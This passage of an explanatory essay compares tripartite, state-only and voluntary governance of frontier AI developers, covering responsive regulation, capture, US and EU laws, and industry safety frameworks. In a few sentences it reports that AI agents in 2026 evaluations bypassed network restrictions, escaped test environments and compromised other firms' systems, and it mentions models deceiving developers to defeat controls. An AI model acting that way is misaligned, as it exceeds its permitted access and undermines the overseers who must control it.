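# Tripartite governance of frontier AI: states, developers and organised civil society

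## What tripartite governance means

Tripartism is a way of regulating business in which a public interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental association, joins the regulator and the regulated firm as a full third party. The group has access to the same information as the regulator, sits in on negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and can take the firm to court if the regulator will not. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite introduced the idea in an article, *Tripartism* (1991), and set it out most fully in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

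Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, work under two other kinds of constraint. State-only rules are binding, but only public authorities can negotiate, monitor and enforce them. Voluntary commitments are safety promises that developers make themselves and can withdraw without legal penalty. Older industries offer some evidence on whether a third party would constrain developers better than either of these, but the evidence is hard to use until it is clear what the third party may do.

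### Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid

Tripartism is part of responsive regulation, a theory Ayres and Braithwaite proposed to resolve a stale debate over whether regulators should punish firms or persuade them. They argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion, move to harsher sanctions only when a firm does not cooperate, and ease off once it does. For example, an inspector who finds poor care in a nursing home talks to the manager first, and threatens to revoke the home's licence only after talk, warnings and fines have failed.

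The strategy borrows from game theory, where "tit-for-tat" means cooperating until the other player cheats, then retaliating, then forgiving as soon as the cheating stops. It depends on repeated dealings. A firm that expects the inspector back next year has a reason to keep its word that a traveller dealing with a foreign customs office only once lacks. Persuasion also helps inspectors get information. Braithwaite saw safety directors take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and ask the inspector to insist on it. Inspectors who behaved like tough enforcers when they arrived heard little of this sort.

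The enforcement pyramid ranks the responses available to a regulator from mildest to most severe. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, the regulator starts with persuasion at the broad base, where most cases end. If persuasion fails, it can escalate to a warning letter, then civil fines, prosecution, temporary closure of the plant or suspension of its licence, and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence.

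The middle layers of the pyramid matter as much as the tip. A regulator whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air will rarely dare to use it, and the stations know that. The regulation scholar Colin Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, calls this a "broken pyramid". His example of a sound one is Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007, under which the regulator can issue compliance notices, secure written undertakings, and use prohibition orders and fixed payment notices before resorting to criminal prosecution. Some lawyers dislike this approach because two firms that commit the same breach may be treated differently. To address this, Scott would require regulators to publish their enforcement policies and practices. Lobel (2025), in *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, applies the model to AI, where the available tools also range from soft and collaborative to hard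 and adversarial.

### Why cooperation invites capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. Some scholars use the term more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who applies it to any process by which special interests affect state intervention. Capture in the narrower sense doesn't require bribery. An inspector who has visited the same chemical plant for ten years, likes its managers and might one day want a job there may start to see missed deadlines as honest mistakes. Ayres and Braithwaite describe an extreme case in which the firm has won over the regulators so completely that they believe what is good for General Motors is good for America.

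Responsive regulation needs the same familiarity between regulators and companies that makes capture likely. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies in the 1980s. They found that agencies tended to cooperate rather than prosecute when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and drew many of those inspectors from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that this pattern fits both healthy cooperation and capture. The usual precautions against capture, such as rotating inspectors and narrowing their discretion, also weaken cooperation.

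Their solution to this bind, tripartism, leaves the inspector free to strike bargains but has a third party watch those bargains and act on the bad ones. On his website, Braithwaite writes that unless there is some third party in the game, money power will capture and corrupt regulation. This claim is much stronger than the book's, whose formal model even treats one kind of capture as beneficial.

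AI regulation looks vulnerable to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* points to fast innovation, the gap in knowledge between industry and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, add that regulators rely on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce. But in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, they found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, after adjusting for comment length. There is therefore little sign that companies are swamping agencies with citations through public comments, though this data cannot show what happens in private meetings. Tran and colleagues, following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, also caution that a rule that suits a company does not prove capture.

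### The three powers

Ayres and Braithwaite define tripartism by three powers of the public interest group:

- The group and all its members have access to all the information that the regulator has.
- The group has a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm make their deals.
- The group has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute, standing being the legal right to bring a case.

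The book's simplest example is a workplace with a union, where the workers elect a health and safety representative. When a government inspector visits, the representative goes round the site too, with the same rights as the company's safety officer, and can ask questions at the closing meeting. The representative later receives the inspection report and copies of any follow-up letters. If the inspector finds a dangerous machine and lets it keep running without good reason, the representative can seek the shutdown or prosecution on the same legal footing as the inspector. When the book came out, most Australian states were reforming their safety law along these lines, with small variations.

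If a representative lacks one of these powers, the others lose much of their value. A representative who cannot read the report has little to negotiate with, and one who cannot prosecute has to rely on persuading the inspector. Representatives also need support beyond their legal powers. A workplace without a union could elect a representative with identical rights, but that person would have no obvious source of legal help or advice on a hazardous chemical. Ayres and Braithwaite write that tripartism "will not work" where the weaker party has no power base and no information base, and they suggest public funding for such help.

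The third party can be self-interested, as a union is when it defends its own members. Flour millers have to buy wheat, so their trade association might be the best watchdog over a cosy arrangement that keeps wheat prices high. Ayres and Braithwaite ask for contestability rather than selflessness, meaning that a rival can replace a group that serves its members badly. In their basic model, the state or a council of interested groups picks one group for the seat, and that group elects its negotiator. Other groups compete for the seat and other candidates compete for the job, so a group or negotiator that grows too friendly with the firm risks being replaced.

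Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism for applying law that legislators had already settled. They thought extending it to rule-making might have merit, but that more than one group would then need to take part. The US Environmental Protection Agency's experiments with negotiated standards had already drawn complaints about a "closed shop". Tripartism therefore presupposes a statute. Without a binding duty on an AI developer, the third party has nothing to enforce, so tripartism can change who may police state rules but cannot replace them.

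The other limit is the evidence. Both the article and the book call the case for tripartism "purely theoretical" and ask for research into where it holds and where it fails. Regulators enthusiastically adopted the pyramid but largely overlooked the third party. Scott, a sympathetic reader, judges the theoretical argument very strong but the empirical side less well developed.

### Three things it resembles

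Public consultation is the most familiar way for outsiders to take part in regulation. In the American version, known as notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites anyone to respond in writing or at a hearing, and must consider the responses before it issues the final text. Commenters have no role in enforcing the rule, and their influence on its text is uncertain. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to that analysis, agencies often cite a comment to build a record that will stand up in court.

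"Multistakeholder" forums bring companies, governments and civil society together, often on internet matters. *Multistakeholderism* (Raymond and DeNardis, 2015) defines the form as two or more classes of actors sharing in the governance of something they regard as public, under procedural rules that spread authority among them. Raymond and DeNardis count four classes (states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society), which yields eleven possible combinations, and find that authority relations vary widely between cases. Tripartism would fit this broad definition, but the label gives almost no indication of who can see documents or bring a case. They also conclude that internet governance often falls short of its own multistakeholder rhetoric.

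The third resemblance is in name. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, uses "tripartism" to mean government, employers and workers dealing with one another as "equal and independent partners". Its guide (ILO, 2013) describes national bodies that discuss economic, social and labour policy, sometimes with other civil society groups, an arrangement it calls "tripartism plus". Collective bargaining, in which unions and employers negotiate pay and conditions, has only two parties. None of these arrangements requires that a union be able to prosecute an employer when the labour inspectorate declines to. Ayres and Braithwaite also distanced themselves from corporatism, the system in which a few recognised organisations hold a monopoly on representing their sector, because they wanted other groups to be able to compete for the third seat.

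### The parties in frontier AI

Two of the three parties are easy to identify. The regulated firms are the frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the regulator is whichever public authority has legal power over them in each jurisdiction. The third party would be organised civil society, meaning standing organisations independent of both the state and developers: unions, consumer and rights organisations, and AI safety groups.

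Testing developers' models does not by itself qualify outside evaluators for the seat. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), companies currently build and decide, independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop", and governments can regulate only within their borders. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators permanent access of the kind employees have. That access could supply a good part of the first power, information, but it does not give evaluators standing to enforce a law, and an evaluator may represent nobody but itself. A public interest group could hire evaluators, much as a union hires a chemist, and still answer to its members for how it uses their findings.

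### Five tests

Whether one arrangement constrains developers better than another comes down to five questions:

1. Does anyone find the violations?
2. Does a sanction follow when a developer will not put things right?
3. How long do discovery and sanction take?
4. What does the arrangement cost, and who pays?
5. Can the public hold the people who make the decisions to account?

Figures on these questions are easy to misread. A rise in recorded violations may mean worse conduct or better inspection. Few prosecutions may mean that a regulator has become too lenient, or that persuasion works because firms believe the threat behind it. The second test therefore concerns cases where persuasion has failed, in which a power that exists only on paper is of little use. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that the authority to halt an AI system is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested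 it.

Responding quickly matters more for AI than for most industries because some harms may be irreversible. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and another firm's. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Whether or not this incident broke any law, an arrangement that took a year to respond to a similar one would do poorly on the third test, however severe the eventual penalty.

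Costs include the regulator's budget, the developer's staff time and the harm done by mistakes, such as holding back a useful system for no good reason, suing for publicity or leaking a secret. Accountability means that decision-makers must explain their decisions afterwards and can face consequences for them. The public interest group must be accountable too, because a group with the power to prosecute exercises public authority without being elected. Ayres and Braithwaite insisted that firms keep their right of appeal to independent courts, and that elected representatives oversee the whole process and be able to curb it.

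## The case for rules made and enforced by the state alone

The most direct way to constrain frontier developers is for elected government alone to make and enforce the rules. A public agency may still consult outsiders or hire them to test models, but it does not share with them its power to negotiate and enforce.

### What only a government can do

A law covers every company within its reach, including those that would never sign a pledge. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has used this argument against relying on his own industry, warning that even if most frontier companies operate safely, a single one that does not can endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

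Governments can also force companies to disclose information they would rather withhold. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account without telling the police. In *AI Governance* (2026), an interview with the civil society alliance CIVICUS, the researcher Caio Machado notes that OpenAI refused to share her chat logs and that the province obtained them only through a lawsuit. OpenAI has since promised to change when it reports users to the police. Machado objects that the company can change its threshold again, and that no independent body can penalise it for breaking the promise. A statute could require companies to disclose such information routinely, without a lawsuit.

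Some of the evidence about a model's risks is itself dangerous, because an evaluator testing whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon has to know a good deal about building one. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, lists resources that the US government has and no company can replicate: classified intelligence, expertise in defending against such weapons, secure computing facilities and the ability to coordinate with other governments. A government can also give an agency or a court the power to stop a developer from releasing a model if the evidence shows it is dangerous.

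The remaining argument is about legitimacy. According to OpenAI's blueprint, no single lab, company or "special interest group" should decide how fast AI advances. A union answers to its members, and many campaign groups answer mainly to their boards and donors. If such a group won a court order against a useful model, the people running the hospitals and small businesses that relied on it could vote for the government but not for the group's leaders. The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, and Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Stanton that voters had signalled that they were unhappy about AI.

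### How far its supporters would go

In September 2026 twenty organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and several AI safety groups. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal law that would set a minimum and leave individual states free to go further.

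Organisations like these could fill the third seat in a tripartite arrangement, yet they asked for neither a seat nor a right to enforce the law. This is some evidence that they see public authority as the more urgent need. They might still accept a larger role, since they described their demands as a minimum.

OpenAI's blueprint appeals to representative government but would give that government little power over the release of models. Before releasing the most capable models, developers would have to submit them for evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that currently tests models by agreement with developers. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. If Congress severely underfunded CAISI, the agency would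 therefore also lose its power to delay releases. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, observes in *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors on which its scheme depends.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would go much further. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Other evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block internal training as well as commercial releases, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret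 decisions. Amodei also wants limits on using much stronger models to improve their successors, and on the pace of the whole industry.

Other developers disagree about whether a regulator should have the power to block a model's release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the published positions of five companies. Microsoft proposed in 2023 that a regulator license models for deployment. Meta rejects review before release, and Google would have developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body.

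A company's support for regulation is weak evidence that the regulation would constrain it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow, so a slowdown may suit the company.

### What binding law now requires

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest of the laws in force. It requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document how they built them. Providers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

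These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a global turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

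These powers may soon be tested. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. It is uncertain whether the Act covers such events. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought a research exemption put this kind of testing outside the law. The scope of the duty to report incidents is also open to argument. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law & AI relies on the provisions' context and purpose, as well as their wording, to work out what companies must report.

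California's SB 53 (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

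SB 53 lets companies set much of the standard themselves. Each developer writes the framework it must obey, and can change it by publishing the new version with a justification. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. If a model escapes and nobody is hurt, the developer generally has to report it only if the damage is catastrophic (more than $1 billion), or if the model deceived the developer to defeat its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report the agents that compromised another firm's systems in 2026.

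New York began with a tougher law and then softened it. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It required an annual independent audit and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version of March 2026 dropped the prohibition and the audit and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) by the law firm Cooley.

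The revised RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) copies much of SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded partly by developers' fees, will administer the act and can make further rules. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, notes in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* that the act gives private parties no right to sue.

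| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk |
| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
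| Power to keep a dangerous model off the market | Yes | No | No |

The American laws provide the base of the enforcement pyramid and part of its middle. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, a fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity. New York can also require a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay its fee before operating there. But neither state can order a company to withdraw a model because it is dangerous, so the regulator can do little more to a developer that ignores persuasion and can afford the fines.

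### The gap in US federal law

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. Several drafts would create new federal duties and preempt, or override, state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a framework that would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the framework did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

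A Senate draft in September looked stronger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. The twenty organisations sent their letter two days after that report, warning the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

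The companies also differ over how much state law federal rules should override. OpenAI would have a federal framework preempt all state laws on the same frontier risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for "surgical" preemption, which would leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

The new Congress may move faster, but it might need enough votes to override a presidential veto. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. Parthasarathy was more hopeful that Republicans would work with Democrats on AI safety. A federal law could still displace SB 53, because the act's own terms give federal law precedence.

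### Evidence from randomly assigned inspections

The best evidence that public enforcement works comes from workplace safety. The effect of inspections is usually hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit after an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore look more dangerous than others, and their injury rates might have fallen even without an inspection after an unusually bad year.

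California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections in high-hazard industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces selected at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26%. The study found no sign of harm to employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. A sample of this size could miss a small loss of jobs, but the results don't support the claim that inspections ruin businesses.

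This is strong evidence for the state's case, since public inspectors with ordinary legal powers made workplaces safer at little visible cost. It does not show that a third party would add nothing, because the study did not compare inspections with and without one. California law also lets a workers' representative accompany the inspector, so the inspectors may have had some help.

The result is harder to apply to frontier AI. California's inspectors could recognise hazards such as an unguarded saw, and the researchers could count injuries in insurance records. Nobody has a comparable list of hazards for a model that might deceive its developer, and the worst outcomes are too rare to count. There are also too few frontier developers for a regulator to run the same experiment. It could still assign assessors to developers at random, which would stop a company from picking a lenient one. Pielemeier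 and colleagues note that Anthropic has proposed this.

### Dependence on the developers

Unlike the California inspectors, who could walk round a site, the Office of Emergency Services mostly reads what developers send it. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports but gives it no power to enter a laboratory or test a model. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, a date that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits.

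Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this reliance on developers as a first step. They argue that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law should let them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. They see SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. But the public checking is the less developed part of this design. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

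Expert staff are also scarce. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared in November 2026, one of its contributors had moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. These moves resemble the pattern Braithwaite and Grabosky found in Australian agencies, where a shared pool of staff was associated with a reluctance to prosecute, though there is nothing improper in them and a regulator has to recruit from somewhere. OpenAI concedes in its blueprint that CAISI would need faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computing to take on significant new duties.

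These weaknesses stem partly from limited funding and from how the laws are drafted. The EU has shown that a legislature can give a regulator the power to evaluate models directly, and New York's fees are one way to pay for staff. Protected whistleblowers can reveal information that a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks, but New York removed its own whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act.

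More money would do less to reduce delay. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. The EU's duties on general-purpose models existed for a year before the Commission could enforce them, and New York's law will take effect more than a year after Hochul first signed it. Delegating rule-making to an agency, as New York has done, should make later changes faster.

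### A state with interests of its own

The argument from legitimacy depends on the government wanting to enforce the law, but governments also want AI companies to succeed. California's legislature opened SB 53 by praising the state's lead in AI innovation, and in the same statute set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, partly to foster more of it.

Officials in Washington who want to promote AI have worked directly against state regulation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, introduced a frontier AI bill in 2026, and the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter. The bill then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A third party with a right to prosecute could not have helped, since there was no statute to enforce. Voters still had some say, as Fiefia went on to unseat a state senator.

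Governments are also customers of AI developers. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a purchasing agreement can override a safety law. Governments can also use their buying power to promote safety. OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from running frontier systems on government devices unless the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation.

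Elections are the main remedy when a government favours the companies it regulates, but voters need to know what it has done, and the state can keep that secret. In California, incident reports and the summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from the public records law. From January 2027 the legislature and the governor will receive an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents the state has reviewed. New York's equivalent starts a year later. Readers of these reports might learn how many incidents occurred, but not which developer was responsible or why the attorney general decided not to sue.

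## The case for voluntary commitments and self-regulation

Few leading developers still argue against all outside checks. By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each called for independent testing of frontier models before release. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a break with the industry's habit of self-reporting. Advocates of self-regulation now argue that companies and private bodies should write most of the rules and do most of the checking, with government in a secondary role.

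### Why leave the rules to industry

Developers know their models best, and they examine a new one before any outsider sees it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) adds that supervising advanced AI will probably require using it, and that government agencies tend to adopt new technology late.

Early laws may also lock in the wrong rules, such as computing thresholds like the one in the EU AI Act. Ball notes that many of these thresholds would have missed the "reasoning" models developers built afterwards, which owe much of their ability to a later stage of training. A company can rewrite its own policy within weeks of noticing such a mistake, while a legislature may need years to amend a statute.

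Ball's political argument is that a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from lawyers, doctors, teachers and anyone else whose work AI threatens. These groups might persuade it to require, for example, that a licensed professional check every piece of legal or medical advice from a model. Regulatory capture of this kind would protect other industries from AI companies, rather than protect AI companies from the public.

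Some developers also object to any delay. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. Meta would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

### From company frameworks to the Paris Call

The main voluntary instrument is the safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will manage severe risks. Most frameworks are "if-then" commitments. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model reaches that level of capability, the developer applies stronger protections against theft and misuse. Under the strictest frameworks, the developer also stops training or withholds the model until those protections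 are ready.

Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Four more companies joined later. Twelve of the twenty published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, were among those that did not. More than two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that both publish one.

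Mistral nevertheless signed the next set of promises, the Paris Call of November 9, 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which contains the text, commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating models and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The signatories also promise to share information about serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use.

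The shutdown promise is fairly specific, and it covers internal models, which many rules neglect. Other promises give developers more discretion. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text contains no deadlines or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the agreement lacked enforcement power, and that it set no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

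### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes something firmer, a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). The industry would fund it, and its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. A federal agency would supervise it and could veto its rules. Google argues that such a body could pay market salaries and keep up with the technology better than an ordinary agency. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

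1. A company becomes a member once it has developed a frontier model. The first test could be SB 53's computing threshold, until experts replace it with a test of dangerous capabilities.
2. Each member publishes its own safety framework and follows it.
3. Before releasing a materially new model, the company attests to the FARO that it has kept to the framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.
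4. Once a year, an independent auditor under contract to the company checks whether it has followed the framework. The company can respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalises the report, which goes to the FARO in confidence.
5. Once the FARO has adopted technical standards, auditors could examine the models themselves.

In its early years, the scheme would detect when a company skipped a test its framework required, but not when the framework required too little. The public would not see the audit reports, and Google reserves no board seat for a public interest group.

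Google compares the FARO to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. That body can expel a firm, which is a serious penalty because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong. Google doesn't specify a comparable penalty for a developer that makes a false attestation, and Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as voluntary. The FARO could be a strong regulator if Congress made membership a condition of releasing a frontier model. Otherwise a developer could leave when the rules became expensive.

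### Ball's market for regulators

Ball proposes that several private regulators compete. A government commission would license regulators that had technical and legal credibility and were independent of the industry. Developers could choose whether to join one, and which. Each regulator would publish standards, certify the developers that met them and audit each developer once a year.

In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm that users cause by misusing its models. If a criminal used a certified company's model to defraud pensioners, the victims could sue the criminal but not the company, unless the company had acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Companies would stay liable for harm from their own use of models, so the firm whose systems OpenAI's agents compromised in 2026 would keep any claim it had.

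Ball expects competition among regulators to hold down costs and produce better methods, such as automated monitoring by AI agents. One regulator might specialise in models that anyone can download, another in robotics. Developers could, however, choose the least demanding regulator, so Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence. Every developer that regulator had certified would then lose its legal protection, which would give careful companies a reason to avoid lax regulators.

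This threat would be hard to carry out. With so few frontier developers, a private regulator might have only two large clients and be unable to afford losing either. The commission might also hesitate to punish a careful company for a rival's failure, and Ball concedes that revocation is a blunt instrument. The private regulator could withdraw protection from a single developer, but it would be acting against its own customer. Ayres and Braithwaite also rely on competition to keep watchdogs honest, but their watchdogs compete to represent the people the law protects, whereas Ball's regulators would compete for the companies' business.

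The protection from lawsuits would also remove a check that victims can now use without a regulator's permission. Ball thinks little of that check because juries with no expertise would write the first AI safety standards, and because by most estimates only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims. As a compromise, legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million.

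### How well companies keep their promises

Three scored assessments cover different parts of the record.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they scored | Public evidence of keeping promises made to the White House | The content of written safety frameworks | Safety practices as a whole |
| Published | August 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
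| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | 50% | 18% | D- |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of compliance. It divides the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023, into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each company on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average score was 53%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

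A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. A firm might guard its weights well without disclosing how. Other scores are generous, since several companies that produced no AI-generated images or audio earned full marks for labelling them. The pattern is still informative because every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public safety information with the government.

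Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed how much companies commit to in their frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a demanding standard for such a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, which makes the commitments hard to break or enforce.

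The newest assessment, the AI Safety Index, is broader and more subjective. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 3, 2026. They chose their own weights, and the Future of Life Institute, which convened them, campaigns on AI risk. The grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell from the previous edition in December 2025, and only Meta's rose. The best grade for preparing for existential risks was a D+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

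### Promises that companies took back

Scores like these can miss the most important change, which is that companies have rewritten some promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits.

Anthropic's case is the best documented. It had committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safety procedures could not keep up with its models. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' frameworks, quotes a later wording in which the company will delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic announced that it was giving up hard unilateral commitments, but did not mention that the commitments it removed included one on deleting model weights.

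A serious defence of this change is that if a cautious developer stops while its rivals continue, it may lose its influence over the technology and leave the lead to someone less careful. Supporters of self-regulation also count the ability to change a promise that would backfire as one of its advantages. But this defence implies that no company can safely make the most important promise alone, so it is a better argument for a rule that binds all developers at once than for leaving the decision to each of them.

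Outsiders also have trouble telling a sensible revision from a convenient one. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened without clear justification, and they ask companies to publish logs of their changes with reasons. Even a good log would not give outsiders any power over the changes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, in ways some observers thought weakened it, no external body could demand a justification or impose consequences.

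### The chemical industry's experiment

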